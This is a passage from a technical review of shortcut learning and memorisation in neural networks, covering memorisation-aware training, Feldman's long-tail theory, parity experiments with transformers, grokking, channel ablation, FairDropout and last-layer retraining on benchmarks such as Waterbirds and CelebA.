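The gains of memorisation-aware training over standard training also depend on which baseline is used. When Pezeshki and colleagues ran standard training with group labels for validation, it reached 66.4% on Waterbirds, 55.1% on CelebA, 72.0% on MultiNLI and 74.0% on CivilComments. Memorisation-aware training improved on these results by 21.7 points on Waterbirds and 35.4 on CelebA, but by only 2.6 on MultiNLI and not at all on CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds with well-tuned standard training, and the gain over that baseline is only 2.6 points.

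Much of the benefit may come from cross-risk minimisation rather than the shift. The networks trained with cross-risk minimisation can also sort examples into groups, by marking those that either network gets wrong, and group DRO can then train on these groups. Without human group labels, this combination matched memorisation-aware training on Waterbirds, at 88.1%, and reached 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% for memorisation-aware training. On CivilComments, the combination reached 72.2%, compared with 68.1%.

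Self-influence scores give more direct evidence about memorisation. Bayat and colleagues estimated them with TRAK for every training image in Waterbirds. After standard training, counter-examples had higher scores than majority examples. After memorisation-aware training, the two groups had similar distributions, and scores were lower overall. Group DRO also lowered the scores of waterbirds on land, but by a smaller amount. The narrower gap between groups is a stronger finding than the overall drop in scores, because TRAK scores are hard to compare between networks.

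The method also assumes that the feature the held-out networks learn most easily is the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues show how this can go wrong with two versions of Colored MNIST whose combined training data are statistically identical. Cross-risk minimisation followed by group DRO raised test accuracy from 37% to 71% when the digit's shape was the core feature, but lowered it from 85% to 57% when colour was. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two cases, so someone has to decide whether the easier feature is the wrong one. Memorisation-aware training should have the same limitation.

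### The case for memorising rare examples

Some rare examples have nothing to do with a shortcut. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner must memorise such examples to get close to the best possible accuracy.

Feldman describes each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. A few are common and many are rare, a pattern called a *long tail*. The central assumption is that a learner can't reliably classify a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example of it. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of around 1/n and are likely to matter in future data, while others are outliers that will hardly ever occur again. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two, so a learner that avoids memorising outliers will also miss useful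 cases.

The theorem puts a price on this:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is an average over the possible frequencies. The ratio τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training set. Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the training set has n = 50,000 examples. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy in a task with ten classes, where the lowest achievable error is about 15%.

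The argument still holds when some labels are wrong, provided that the label on a lone example is more likely to be right than any other label. It doesn't apply to a mislabelled example from a well-represented subpopulation, because the model can learn the correct label from the other examples. Feldman notes that in that case memorising the wrong label can do harm.

Feldman and Zhang found evidence for the theory in real image sets. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. They also found 1,641 pairs of ImageNet images in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 2.9% of the test images, and most of these test images depended on a single training image.

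Part of the benefit of memorising comes from how people collected the data. When the effect exceeded 40 points, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and those pairs were mostly separate photographs of similar-looking things. Feldman and Zhang warn that methods that limit memorisation will therefore harm under-represented subpopulations most.

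Feldman's results differ from those of Bayat and colleagues because the two models make opposite assumptions about memorised details. In Feldman's model, fitting one member of a subpopulation helps with the others, whereas Bayat and colleagues treat the details as noise that never recurs, so memorising them can't help with any new example.

Whether a network needs to memorise cows on sand depends on what it has learned. Feldman points out that subpopulations depend on the learner's internal representation and needn't match human categories. A network that classifies by background has to learn cows on sand as a separate subpopulation from only a few examples, while one that has learned the animal's shape can classify them using what it learned from cows on grass. Memorising counter-examples may therefore be the best response to a poor representation and still prevent the network from learning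 a better one.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* notes that it is still an open question whether the formal theory describes typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### Harmless and harmful memorisation

Bayat and colleagues accept that memorising can be useful and even essential. They distinguish three kinds, which they call good, bad and ugly, and illustrate them with a regression task. The target is a smooth function of one core feature plus a small random error in each label. The inputs also include noise that differs between examples, and training continues until the loss is below one millionth.

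| Size of the noise inputs | What the model learned | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | The true function, with the label errors memorised through the noise inputs | Good |
| 0.001 | Only part of the true function, with the rest memorised through the noise inputs | Bad |
| 0 | A jagged curve through every wrong label | Ugly |

In the good case, the model's curve has a narrow spike at each training point, and its predictions elsewhere remain accurate. In the bad case, the noise inputs are strong enough to replace much of the core feature. In the ugly case, the model can only use the core feature to fit the label errors, so it distorts the function everywhere. Early stopping can usually prevent this.

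Removing the noise inputs thus rescued the classifier, whose core feature fitted every label, but ruined the regression model, whose core feature could not fit them all. When some labels are wrong, some room to memorise helps the model learn the general rule.

Bayat and colleagues compare their good memorisation to the kind that Feldman and Zhang studied, but the two match only partly. In the regression task, memorising the label errors neither harms nor improves predictions on new data. This shows that memorisation can be harmless, whereas Feldman argues that memorising rare examples makes a learner more accurate.

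A developer also can't use the distinction to predict which kind of memorisation a network will show. The same training procedure produced both the good and the bad case, and only the size of the noise differed. Bayat and colleagues say the difference becomes visible only on held-out data, and they leave separating the cases to future work.

Memorisation-aware training also doesn't distinguish between counter-examples, rare examples and mislabelled ones. It raises the loss on any example that the held-out network confidently gets wrong, whether that is a cow on sand, the only animal of its breed or a camel mislabelled "cow". This pushes the network to fit the rare breed harder, much as Feldman would recommend, but it probably also encourages harmful memorisation of the wrong label. The method can still reduce memorisation of counter-examples, because learning the core feature is an easier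 way to fit them, but the core feature doesn't help the network fit a wrong label.

A finer distinction would separate unusual animals from unusual backgrounds. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that scores based on a network's loss can't do this, because the shortcut dominates them. When they removed the backgrounds from Waterbirds, the scores of individual images changed considerably. A common bird on an unusual background can therefore look harder than a rare bird on its usual one.

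They therefore train two networks. The first gives extra weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which makes it rely on the background. The second trains with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its logits. Memorisation-aware training makes a similar shift, but with held-out predictions. An image's cumulative loss in the first network is its background score, and its cumulative loss in the second is its bird score. Fazla and Hashemi used these scores to select a tenth of the Waterbirds training set, and standard training on that selection raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

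## When a stronger shortcut leads to the right rule

In most of the experiments so far, a stronger shortcut made the core feature harder to learn. Chou and Hoang found a task where it can have the opposite effect. One type of network learned the right rule in most runs when the shortcut was strong and in none when it was useless.

### The task and the results

The task is to give the parity (odd or even) of the sum of five whole numbers, with the parity of the largest number as the shortcut. Changing one number can turn a majority example into a counter-example:

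| Sequence | Sum | Largest number | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 14, 2, 7 | 34, even | 14, even | Right |
| 3, 8, 14, 2, 6 | 33, odd | 14, even | Wrong |

Chou and Hoang trained small *transformers*, the type of network used in current language models, on 16,384 sequences for 15,000 epochs. Each network had one or two layers, with one or two *attention heads* per layer. Attention heads control how much information each position in the sequence receives from the others. Chou and Hoang varied the shortcut's hit rate, the share of training examples on which it is right, and ran every setting with 30 random seeds. At a hit rate of 90%, about 1,640 of the training sequences are counter-examples.

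The success rates, meaning the share of runs that reached 100% on the reversed test set at any logged epoch, were:

| Network | Hit rate 50% | Hit rate 70% | Hit rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

With 30 runs per setting, the rise from 0% to 77% and the fall from 33% to 0% are both very unlikely to be due to chance.

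At a 90% hit rate, all four types of network learned the shortcut first. Their accuracy soon approached 100% on sequences where the shortcut holds and zero on the reversed set. Nearly all the one-layer networks stayed at those levels. In the two-layer networks that succeeded, accuracy on the reversed set began to rise after anything from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs, while accuracy on the other sequences stayed high. Some of the failed runs might therefore have succeeded with more training.

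The attention heads showed the same split. In one-layer, one-head networks, 99% of the attention went to the largest number. In two-layer, two-head networks, the largest number received 62% after failed runs and 22% after successful ones. The second figure is close to 20%, an equal share for each of the five numbers. These figures come from one sample sequence.

### Shortcut saturation

Chou and Hoang attribute the result to *shortcut saturation*. Once a network relies on a strong shortcut, its loss on majority examples is close to zero and their gradients almost vanish. The counter-examples still have a high loss, so their gradients dominate and push the network towards the right rule. A two-layer network can learn both this rule and the shortcut, while in a one-layer network the two compete for the same weights. At a 50% hit rate, the shortcut never saturates and neither kind of example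 dominates the gradient.

As evidence, they divided the size of the average gradient on sequences where the shortcut fails by its size on sequences where the shortcut holds. At a 50% hit rate, this ratio was 0.99 in two-layer, two-head networks. At 90%, it was 8.8 in one-layer networks with one head, 10.6 in one-layer networks with two heads, and 16.8 in two-layer, two-head networks. In two-layer networks with one head, the ratio averaged 26.7, but a few extreme runs raised that average, and the median was 12.1.

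At a ratio of nine, the two groups pull equally hard in total, as in the four-point linear model, because the training set has nine times as many majority examples as counter-examples. Counter-examples dominate only when the ratio exceeds nine, and at 16.8 their total pull is nearly twice that of the majority. Chou and Hoang also treat nine as a minimum, and suggest that the change inside the two-layer networks shrinks the majority's gradient further. If so, the amount above nine may be partly a result of learning the rule rather than a cause of it.

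Saturation also weakens the total pull towards the parity rule, because majority examples obey that rule too and can teach it as well as counter-examples can. At the start of training, every example pulls with a strength of 0.5. Once the network gives the shortcut's label a probability of 90%, a majority example pulls with a strength of 0.1 and a counter-example with 0.9. If 90% of the examples are in the majority, the average pull is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, almost two thirds less than at the start. In the proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar, this loss of gradient stops a network from learning the exclusive-or rule.

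The rest of the evidence is correlational. Chou and Hoang count the early conflict between the gradients as over once the cosine similarity rises above −0.1. By this measure, the conflict also ended in the two-layer, two-head networks trained at a 50% hit rate, but none of them learned the rule. Chou and Hoang didn't test reweighting, which would have changed the balance of gradients directly.

One variant of the task is hard to reconcile with saturation. The label is the remainder when the sum is divided by three, and the shortcut is the remainder when the first number is divided by three. With three possible labels, a useless shortcut is right a third of the time. Two-layer, two-head networks learned the rule in 93% of runs when the shortcut's hit rate was 15%, in no runs when it was 33%, and in 90% of runs when it was 50%. Chou and Hoang conclude that any departure from the chance level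 helps, because one side eventually saturates.

But at 15%, the shortcut only makes one of the three labels unlikely. If the other two are equally common, a network that uses the shortcut alone can give the correct label a probability of about 43% on the larger group of examples. Its loss there is 0.86, compared with 1.10 for guessing. This is far from saturation, so something else must have led these networks to learn the rule.

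### Is balance harmful, or is parity hard to learn?

At a 50% hit rate, neither the largest number nor any four of the five numbers together help predict the label. A network that has worked out the parity of four numbers still guesses no better than chance, so training doesn't reward it for learning part of the rule. Failure in this setting may reflect how hard parity is to learn without help, rather than any harm from balanced data.

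Independent evidence comes from Lee and No (2026), who in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* trained transformers to continue patterns of zeros and ones, in which simple rules produce each row from the one before. When each new digit was the parity of three digits in the previous row, the networks rarely learned the rule within 50,000 updates. When it was the parity of two, they learned it faster if every starting row in training contained 13 to 15 ones out of 20. This imbalance makes single digits slightly informative about the new digit. The test rows had no such imbalance, so a bias in the training data had helped the networks learn a rule that holds without it.

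The shortcut in Chou and Hoang's task introduces a similar bias. If the sequences are otherwise random, then at a hit rate of 50%, the parity of the number in any one position matches the label in 50% of training examples. This rises to about 54% at a hit rate of 70% and about 58% at a hit rate of 90%. The network can therefore lower its loss by learning to tell odd numbers from even ones, which it also has to do to work out the parity of the sum.

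Measurements inside the networks fit this explanation. Chou and Hoang calculated the correlation between the output of the attention heads and the parity of each number, which can be at most 0.867. When the networks relied most on the largest number, the correlation was 0.80 in two-layer, two-head networks trained at a 90% hit rate, and 0.29 in those trained at 50%. It was also 0.74 in the one-layer, one-head networks that never learned the rule, so recognising odd numbers is only a first step towards learning it.

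*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes this effect as turning a parity into a "staircase", in which the easy parts of a rule lead to the harder ones. Bias alone may not be enough. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), ordinary fully connected networks trained on strongly biased inputs fitted their training data but made errors on unbiased inputs. The paper proposes starting with biased inputs and switching to unbiased ones later. Starting at a 90% hit rate and switching to 50% would be a good test of whether Chou and Hoang's networks need the shortcut only at the beginning.

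A strong shortcut might even help a network learn the right rule without teaching it anything useful about that rule. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that networks learned parity in fewer steps from a small, repeated dataset than from a large one, even after the researchers had removed the chance imbalances in the inputs. Training first on random labels helped about as much as training first on real ones. They think the small dataset makes the later layer grow faster, which speeds up learning in the first layer. A shortcut could have the same effect, regardless of which feature it relies on.

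Chou and Hoang's own easier version of the task is the best evidence against the idea that balance is harmful. With numbers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, two-layer, two-head networks learned the rule in all ten runs at every hit rate, including the balanced 50%. The smaller range makes the task easier in two ways. It cuts the number of possible sequences from 3.2 million to 161,051, so a training set of 16,384 would cover about a tenth of them instead of a two-hundredth. And because the order of the numbers doesn't affect the label, a network that ignored order would have only 3,003 combinations to learn, and could have memorised most of them.

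This limits what the result implies about subsampling, which should still work when a network can learn the core feature without help, as seems to have happened with birds and hair colour. Chou and Hoang didn't compare their result with subsampling or any other method of correcting for a shortcut.

### When the shortcut uses separate inputs

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, got the opposite result on a similar task. The label was the parity of one set of inputs, and the shortcut was the parity of a smaller, non-overlapping set. In one experiment, the sets had ten and four inputs. The network learned the rule more slowly when the shortcut was stronger or simpler, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the rule delayed learning. The hit rate had little effect up to a threshold, above which training time rose steeply. Even at a 99% hit rate, the network eventually learned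 the rule perfectly.

The most plausible reason for the difference is that Chou and Hoang's shortcut overlaps with the rule. Their networks have to add five numbers, and the shortcut is the largest of the five, so learning it teaches them part of the rule. In Qiu and colleagues' task, the shortcut is on a separate input, so learning it teaches the network nothing about the inputs that matter and only reduces the gradient from the majority examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar's shortcut is also on a separate input. Real shortcuts may more often resemble these two tasks than Chou and Hoang's, since the background in a photograph is separate from the animal.

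The experiments also differ in their data and optimisers. Qiu and colleagues drew fresh examples at every step, so their network could not memorise, and they used ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Chou and Hoang used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with a weight penalty. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed. This could keep a network learning after the shortcut has saturated. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with Adam learned the core feature better than those trained with stochastic gradient descent on Qiu and colleagues' data, and had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. No one has yet tested whether Chou and Hoang's result depends on the optimiser.

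A second layer also helps in fewer settings than a strong shortcut does. It still helped when the shortcut was the parity of the first number instead of the largest. But when the label was the sum's remainder after division by three and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, one-layer, one-head networks did best, succeeding in 50% of runs. No two-layer network succeeded in more than 27%. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal.

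### Did the failed networks memorise their training data?

Training accuracy would show whether the failed networks ignored their counter-examples or memorised them, but Chou and Hoang plot accuracy only on the two test sets. Other measurements give some indirect evidence.

At a 90% hit rate, the one-layer networks' gradient ratios of 8.8 and 10.6 suggest that they mostly ignored the counter-examples rather than memorising them. The ratio seems to have been measured on the test sequences. If a network had memorised its training counter-examples, they would no longer have limited its confidence in the shortcut, and its gradient on new majority examples would have shrunk. The ratio would then probably have risen well above nine, unless the weight penalty kept the network's confidence down. The higher ratios in two-layer networks could come from learning the rule in some runs and memorising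 in others.

At a 50% hit rate, memorisation seems more likely. Until a network learns the parity rule, the labels are effectively random for it, and large networks can fit random labels. In So and colleagues' experiments with the parity of three digits, networks fitted the smaller training sets but rarely learned the rule. Memorisation could also explain why the smallest network in Chou and Hoang's experiment learned the rule in ten of its 30 balanced runs and the largest in none. Larger networks memorise more easily, and memorisation can stop learning by removing the remaining loss. If so, a useful shortcut helps a large network find part of the rule before it has memorised all the examples.

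### Losing the rule again

Chou and Hoang repeated the experiment with a weight penalty of 0.4 instead of 0.1. At a 90% hit rate, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks (70%) reached 100% on the reversed set, compared with 23 with the smaller penalty. However, 15 of the 21 later relapsed, so the success rate at the end of training was 20%.

The criterion for success can also be too strict. With the weaker penalty, a one-layer, two-head network reached 99.95% on the reversed set at around epoch 2,400, which is one error in 2,048 sequences, and then fell to 3%. It counts as a failure, but would have counted as a success if it had got that last sequence right before collapsing.

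The cause of these relapses is uncertain. A stronger penalty discourages large weights more strongly, and the shortcut may need smaller weights than the full rule. Training may also be unstable. Chou and Hoang call the relapses "slingshot" regressions, a term for sudden swings in the loss during long training runs.

### Comparison with grokking

A long delay followed by success resembles *grokking*, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines by the long gap between reaching near-perfect accuracy on the training data and reaching it on the test data. In a typical case from *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), a small transformer memorises its training examples in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) within a few hundred epochs, but its test accuracy stays at chance for tens of thousands of epochs before suddenly rising.

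Chou and Hoang's networks differ from this pattern during the delay, because their accuracy on the reversed set is close to zero rather than at chance. They may also still have a high loss on their training counter-examples, which would directly drive further changes to their weights. A network that is grokking has already fitted all its training data, so something else has to drive the change, such as a weight penalty that favours a rule with smaller weights. Whether the delay under a shortcut is a form of grokking therefore depends on whether the network memorised its counter-examples first.

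Parity doesn't always lead to grokking. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 networks trained on modular multiplication grokked, but those trained on a parity of a few inputs learned the rule without memorising first. The paper's theory predicts grokking only if a network can memorise the training set and needs much larger weights to memorise it than to apply the rule. For parity, memorising took smaller weights than applying the rule.

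The effect of a weight penalty also differs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, a stronger penalty reliably made networks generalise sooner. In Chou and Hoang's two-layer, two-head networks at a 90% hit rate, a stronger penalty did not make success more common and made it much less stable.

Grokking networks can also lose what they have learned. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on part of MNIST for ten million steps without a weight penalty. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. A transformer trained on modular addition collapsed in the same way. A weight penalty reduced the drop in the MNIST network, but most of Chou and Hoang's relapses occurred with the stronger of two penalties. The collapses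 may have different causes, because Chou and Hoang's networks returned to a shortcut that fits 90% of the training data, and the MNIST network had no such shortcut.

Work on other tasks has found the same rise and fall of a shortcut. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies transformers trained to decide whether a chain of links joins two points in a graph. The part of the weights that carries out a rough heuristic first grew and then shrank, while the part that carries out a correct algorithm kept growing. The transformers learned the algorithm when nearly all the training graphs were small enough for them to solve, but tended to rely on the heuristic when too many were larger. Removing graphs that were too large to solve helped these transformers learn the right method, whereas Chou and Hoang's networks needed the examples on which their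 first method failed.

A delay of this kind doesn't require a deep network or a change of strategy. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) showed in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* that a linear model can fit its training set long before its test accuracy peaks. The model adds a constant to its output, and the best value for new data is zero. Early in training, the constant depends on how many examples each class has. Later it depends on the few examples closest to the boundary. If most of them belong to one class, the constant moves away from zero and test accuracy can fall. The constant stays within a fixed limit while the other weights grow like ln t, so its influence slowly fades, as the shortcut's does in the four-point model.

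## Where in the network counter-examples are stored

If a network has memorised a counter-example, some of its weights must hold the exception. Self-influence scores can show which examples a network has memorised, but not where. To find where, You et al. removed small parts of a network trained on Waterbirds and checked which groups were affected. They concluded that a few "critical neurons" hold the memorised counter-examples. Research on retraining a network's last layer explains failures on counter-examples differently, proposing that the network has learned to recognise the birds but gives that information too little weight.

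### Removing a few channels

An image network such as ResNet50 consists of layers of *channels*, each of which responds to one pattern, such as an edge or a texture, wherever it occurs in the image. You and colleagues ranked the channels in two ways:

- **By gradient.** For each group, they computed how strongly the group's loss depends on each channel's weights. Every group therefore has its own ranking.
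- **By weight size.** They ranked channels by the length of their weight vectors, which gives one ranking for all groups.

They then set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured each group's training accuracy again. The largest shift in a minority group was 11.96 percentage points, after zeroing two channels chosen by gradient. The largest shift in a majority group was 2.15 points, after zeroing three channels.

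For channels chosen by weight size, they also measured test accuracy. The shifts, in percentage points and without their direction, were:

| Channels removed | Measured on | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training set | 1.00 | 4.90 | 3.57 | 0.38 |
| 1 | Test set | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Training set | 0.57 | 3.07 | 7.15 | 0.18 |
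| 2 | Test set | 1.51 | 2.48 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Training set | 0.94 | 1.63 | 10.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Test set | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The difference between training and test results is the best evidence for memorisation. A channel that helped the network recognise waterbirds in general should matter as much for new waterbirds on land as for those in the training set.

You et al. also removed the top three channels from one layer at a time. This again affected the minority groups more, and the layers with the largest effects were spread across the early part of the network, not confined to the last few layers.

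### Stored exceptions or borderline examples?

The traced network had memorised few counter-examples. In the training set, it correctly classified 88 of the 184 landbirds on water and 39 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so it misclassified 113 of the 240 counter-examples. At its test accuracy on these groups, it would have classified about 98 of them correctly without training on them, which leaves roughly 30 that it fitted by memorising. The shifts are also small in absolute terms, since 11.96 points is 22 landbirds on water and 10.72 points is six waterbirds on land.

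Groups with low accuracy may also be more sensitive to any damage to the network, because more of their examples lie close to the decision boundary. Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution, and removing a channel lowers every margin by a tenth of a standard deviation. Given the network's training accuracies, accuracy would fall by 0.7 and 0.6 points in the two majority groups, and by 4.0 and 3.6 points in the two minority groups. These figures are close to the measured shifts for one channel, although the calculation does not involve memorisation.

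The same calculation predicts losses of 3.7 and 4.0 points for the minority groups at test, where the measured shifts were 0.89 and 1.25. Borderline examples therefore can't fully explain the results, and some memorisation in these channels is plausible. But the pattern is erratic. For landbirds on water, removing three channels affected test accuracy more than training accuracy. The training shift for this group fell from 4.90 points with one channel removed to 1.63 with three, then rose to 20.72 with five.

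You et al. repeated the test with two other kinds of damage. Replacing the chosen channels' weights with small random ones lowered minority training accuracy by 2 to 12 points and changed majority accuracy by at most 2.6. This is a weak check, because weights close to zero have almost the same effect as removing the channels. Adding noise to the existing weights usually had a much smaller effect, again mostly on the minority groups. Minority training accuracy fell every time in both experiments, while majority accuracy sometimes rose.

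Both experiments damage the same channels as before, so neither tests whether those channels are special. Testing that would require damaging randomly chosen channels as well. A comparison with majority examples equally close to the boundary would show whether rarity matters. The CelebA results suggest that rarity may not be the whole explanation. Removing one to three channels shifted accuracy on blond men by 9 to 10 points, but it also shifted accuracy on another group, apparently blond women, by about 5 points. The training set contains 22,880 blond women, so they are not rare.

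You et al. also built a training method on this idea. After 40 epochs of standard training, they make a copy of the network without the top 0.01% of channels (about three in a ResNet50). They then train the full network to produce features similar to the copy's, making a new copy every epoch. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 57.8% on CelebA.

These gains support the theory less strongly than they seem to, because the method also changes the loss function and adds a contrastive objective, which pulls together the features of two altered versions of an image. You et al. do not report a version in which the copy loses random channels, or one in which it loses no channels. The result also depends on the settings. With ten epochs of this training instead of 20, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 55.0%, which is lower than with standard training.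 The 80.9% result is still below the 85.5% reached by well-tuned standard training.

### Giving each example its own neurons

Nanfack and Belilovsky traced individual examples instead of groups, using a method that Maini and colleagues had developed for mislabelled images. For each CelebA portrait, the method removes one neuron at a time until the prediction flips. At each step it chooses the neuron whose removal most raises the loss on that portrait while having little effect on a random batch of other images. They applied the method to portraits of 100 blond men and 100 people from the other groups.

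Predictions for blond men flipped after fewer neurons were removed, which could again be because these examples are closer to the decision boundary. Removing the neurons traced from one blond man also raised worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases. Closeness to the boundary explains this less easily. Those neurons had kept that man correctly classified, so one might expect the network to predict "blond" less often without them and do worse on other blond men. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would strengthen the evidence here too.

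FairDropout, their training method, decides in advance where memorisation should go. It is a version of *example-tied dropout*, also from Maini and colleagues, and works as follows:

1. It divides the neurons of one layer into a shared part and a memorising part.
2. It assigns each training example a fixed random selection of the memorising neurons.
3. During training, an example activates all the shared neurons but only its own memorising neurons.
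4. At test time, the network uses only the shared neurons.

In a layer of 1,000 neurons with both settings at 0.2, 200 neurons are shared, and each example gets about 160 of the other 800. Every example updates the shared neurons, so a detail of one photograph competes there with details from all the other photographs. Fewer examples update the 160 neurons assigned to that photograph, so those neurons can fit such details more easily.

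On CelebA, a network trained in this way had a worst-group accuracy of about 45% with its memorising neurons kept at test time, much like a standard network. With those neurons removed, the same network reached about 80%. This comparison is more convincing than the channel removals because the training procedure fixed the neurons beforehand, so no one selected them for their effect. All four groups must have reached at least about 80%, so the improvement on one group didn't leave another with low accuracy.

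Nanfack and Belilovsky then compared FairDropout with 17 other methods on five datasets. No method had group labels, even for tuning. MetaShift consists of photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. MIMIC-CXR consists of chest X-rays, with the patient's race and gender as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Standard training | FairDropout | Best other method that doesn't retrain the last layer |
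|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 57.6% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| CelebA | 69.1% | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 85.9% | 83.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 70.3% | 66.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6% | 70.6% | 68.7% |

FairDropout came first in each row, but several of the margins are within the variation between its three runs. On Waterbirds it was level with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and does not target particular neurons.

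Some of the gain may come from having less capacity. With a small memorising allocation on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 56.1% when half the layer was shared and 71.7% when only a fifth was. The comparison doesn't include ordinary dropout or a narrower layer, either of which would help to show how much of the gain comes from reduced capacity. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that they assumed, but did not test, that the shared neurons memorise less.

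### Retraining only the last layer

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn an image into a list of features, which are 2,048 numbers in a ResNet50. The last layer is linear, so it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) investigates whether reliance on shortcuts comes from the features or from these final weights.

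Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), first trains a network in the standard way. It then discards the last layer, keeps the other layers fixed and fits a logistic regression to the features of held-out examples, using the same number from each group. A penalty sets many of the new weights to zero, and the method averages the results of ten fits on different balanced subsets. On Waterbirds, each fit uses about 500 images.

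| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These worst-group accuracies are similar to those of group DRO, although DFR needs group labels only for the held-out examples. The largest difference is on MultiNLI, where group DRO scores three points higher.

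Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether networks had learned the core feature, the bird, by showing them birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on a 95% majority scored 73.8% on the worst group with ordinary backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. A network trained without any counter-examples scored 38.4% and 94.0%, and one trained only on birds with grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The output for a whole image was roughly the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The network seems to compute the two separately, much as a linear model would, with the background outweighing the bird.

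If the features are already good, methods that train the whole network to resist the shortcut should not improve them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this. On Waterbirds, standard training reached 68.8% accuracy on the worst group and group DRO reached 90.6%. Retraining the last layer of both networks changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. On the other datasets too, no method that targets group differences gave features more than one or two points better than those of standard training. Strong regularisation had little effect on the features on most datasets, but the choice of pretraining had a large effect.

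### How pretraining and training length affect the features

On Waterbirds, most of the core feature comes from pretraining on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layers of networks with and without each stage of training:

| Features come from | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

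Training on Waterbirds thus added only about four points beyond ImageNet pretraining. CelebA and a five-class version of Colored MNIST provide better evidence that networks learn a core feature during standard training itself, despite a shortcut. The Colored MNIST network was small and trained from scratch. At a 95% majority, retraining raised its worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the shortcut. At a 99.5% majority, retraining raised it from 0% to 80.4%.

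Retraining the last layer can succeed even if the network hadn't learned the core feature for the task, since general-purpose features may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this with images that showed a simple digit above a harder picture. A network trained only on the digits, with its last layer retrained, could tell coats from dresses in the lower half with 92.1% accuracy, but cars from trucks with only 61.4%. When the digit predicted the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, networks trained on the full images did better than this baseline in every case. When the digit always predicted the label, they did better only if the lower half was another digit.

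As in the linear models, the network learns the shortcut first. Fazla and Hashemi found that the shortcut's share of the output converges much sooner than the core feature's. Hill and colleagues suspected that long training might cause *neural collapse*, in which all training examples of a class end up with nearly the same features. The majority would then dominate each class's average. But they saw no collapse on the four usual datasets, even after training for more than three times the normal number of steps.

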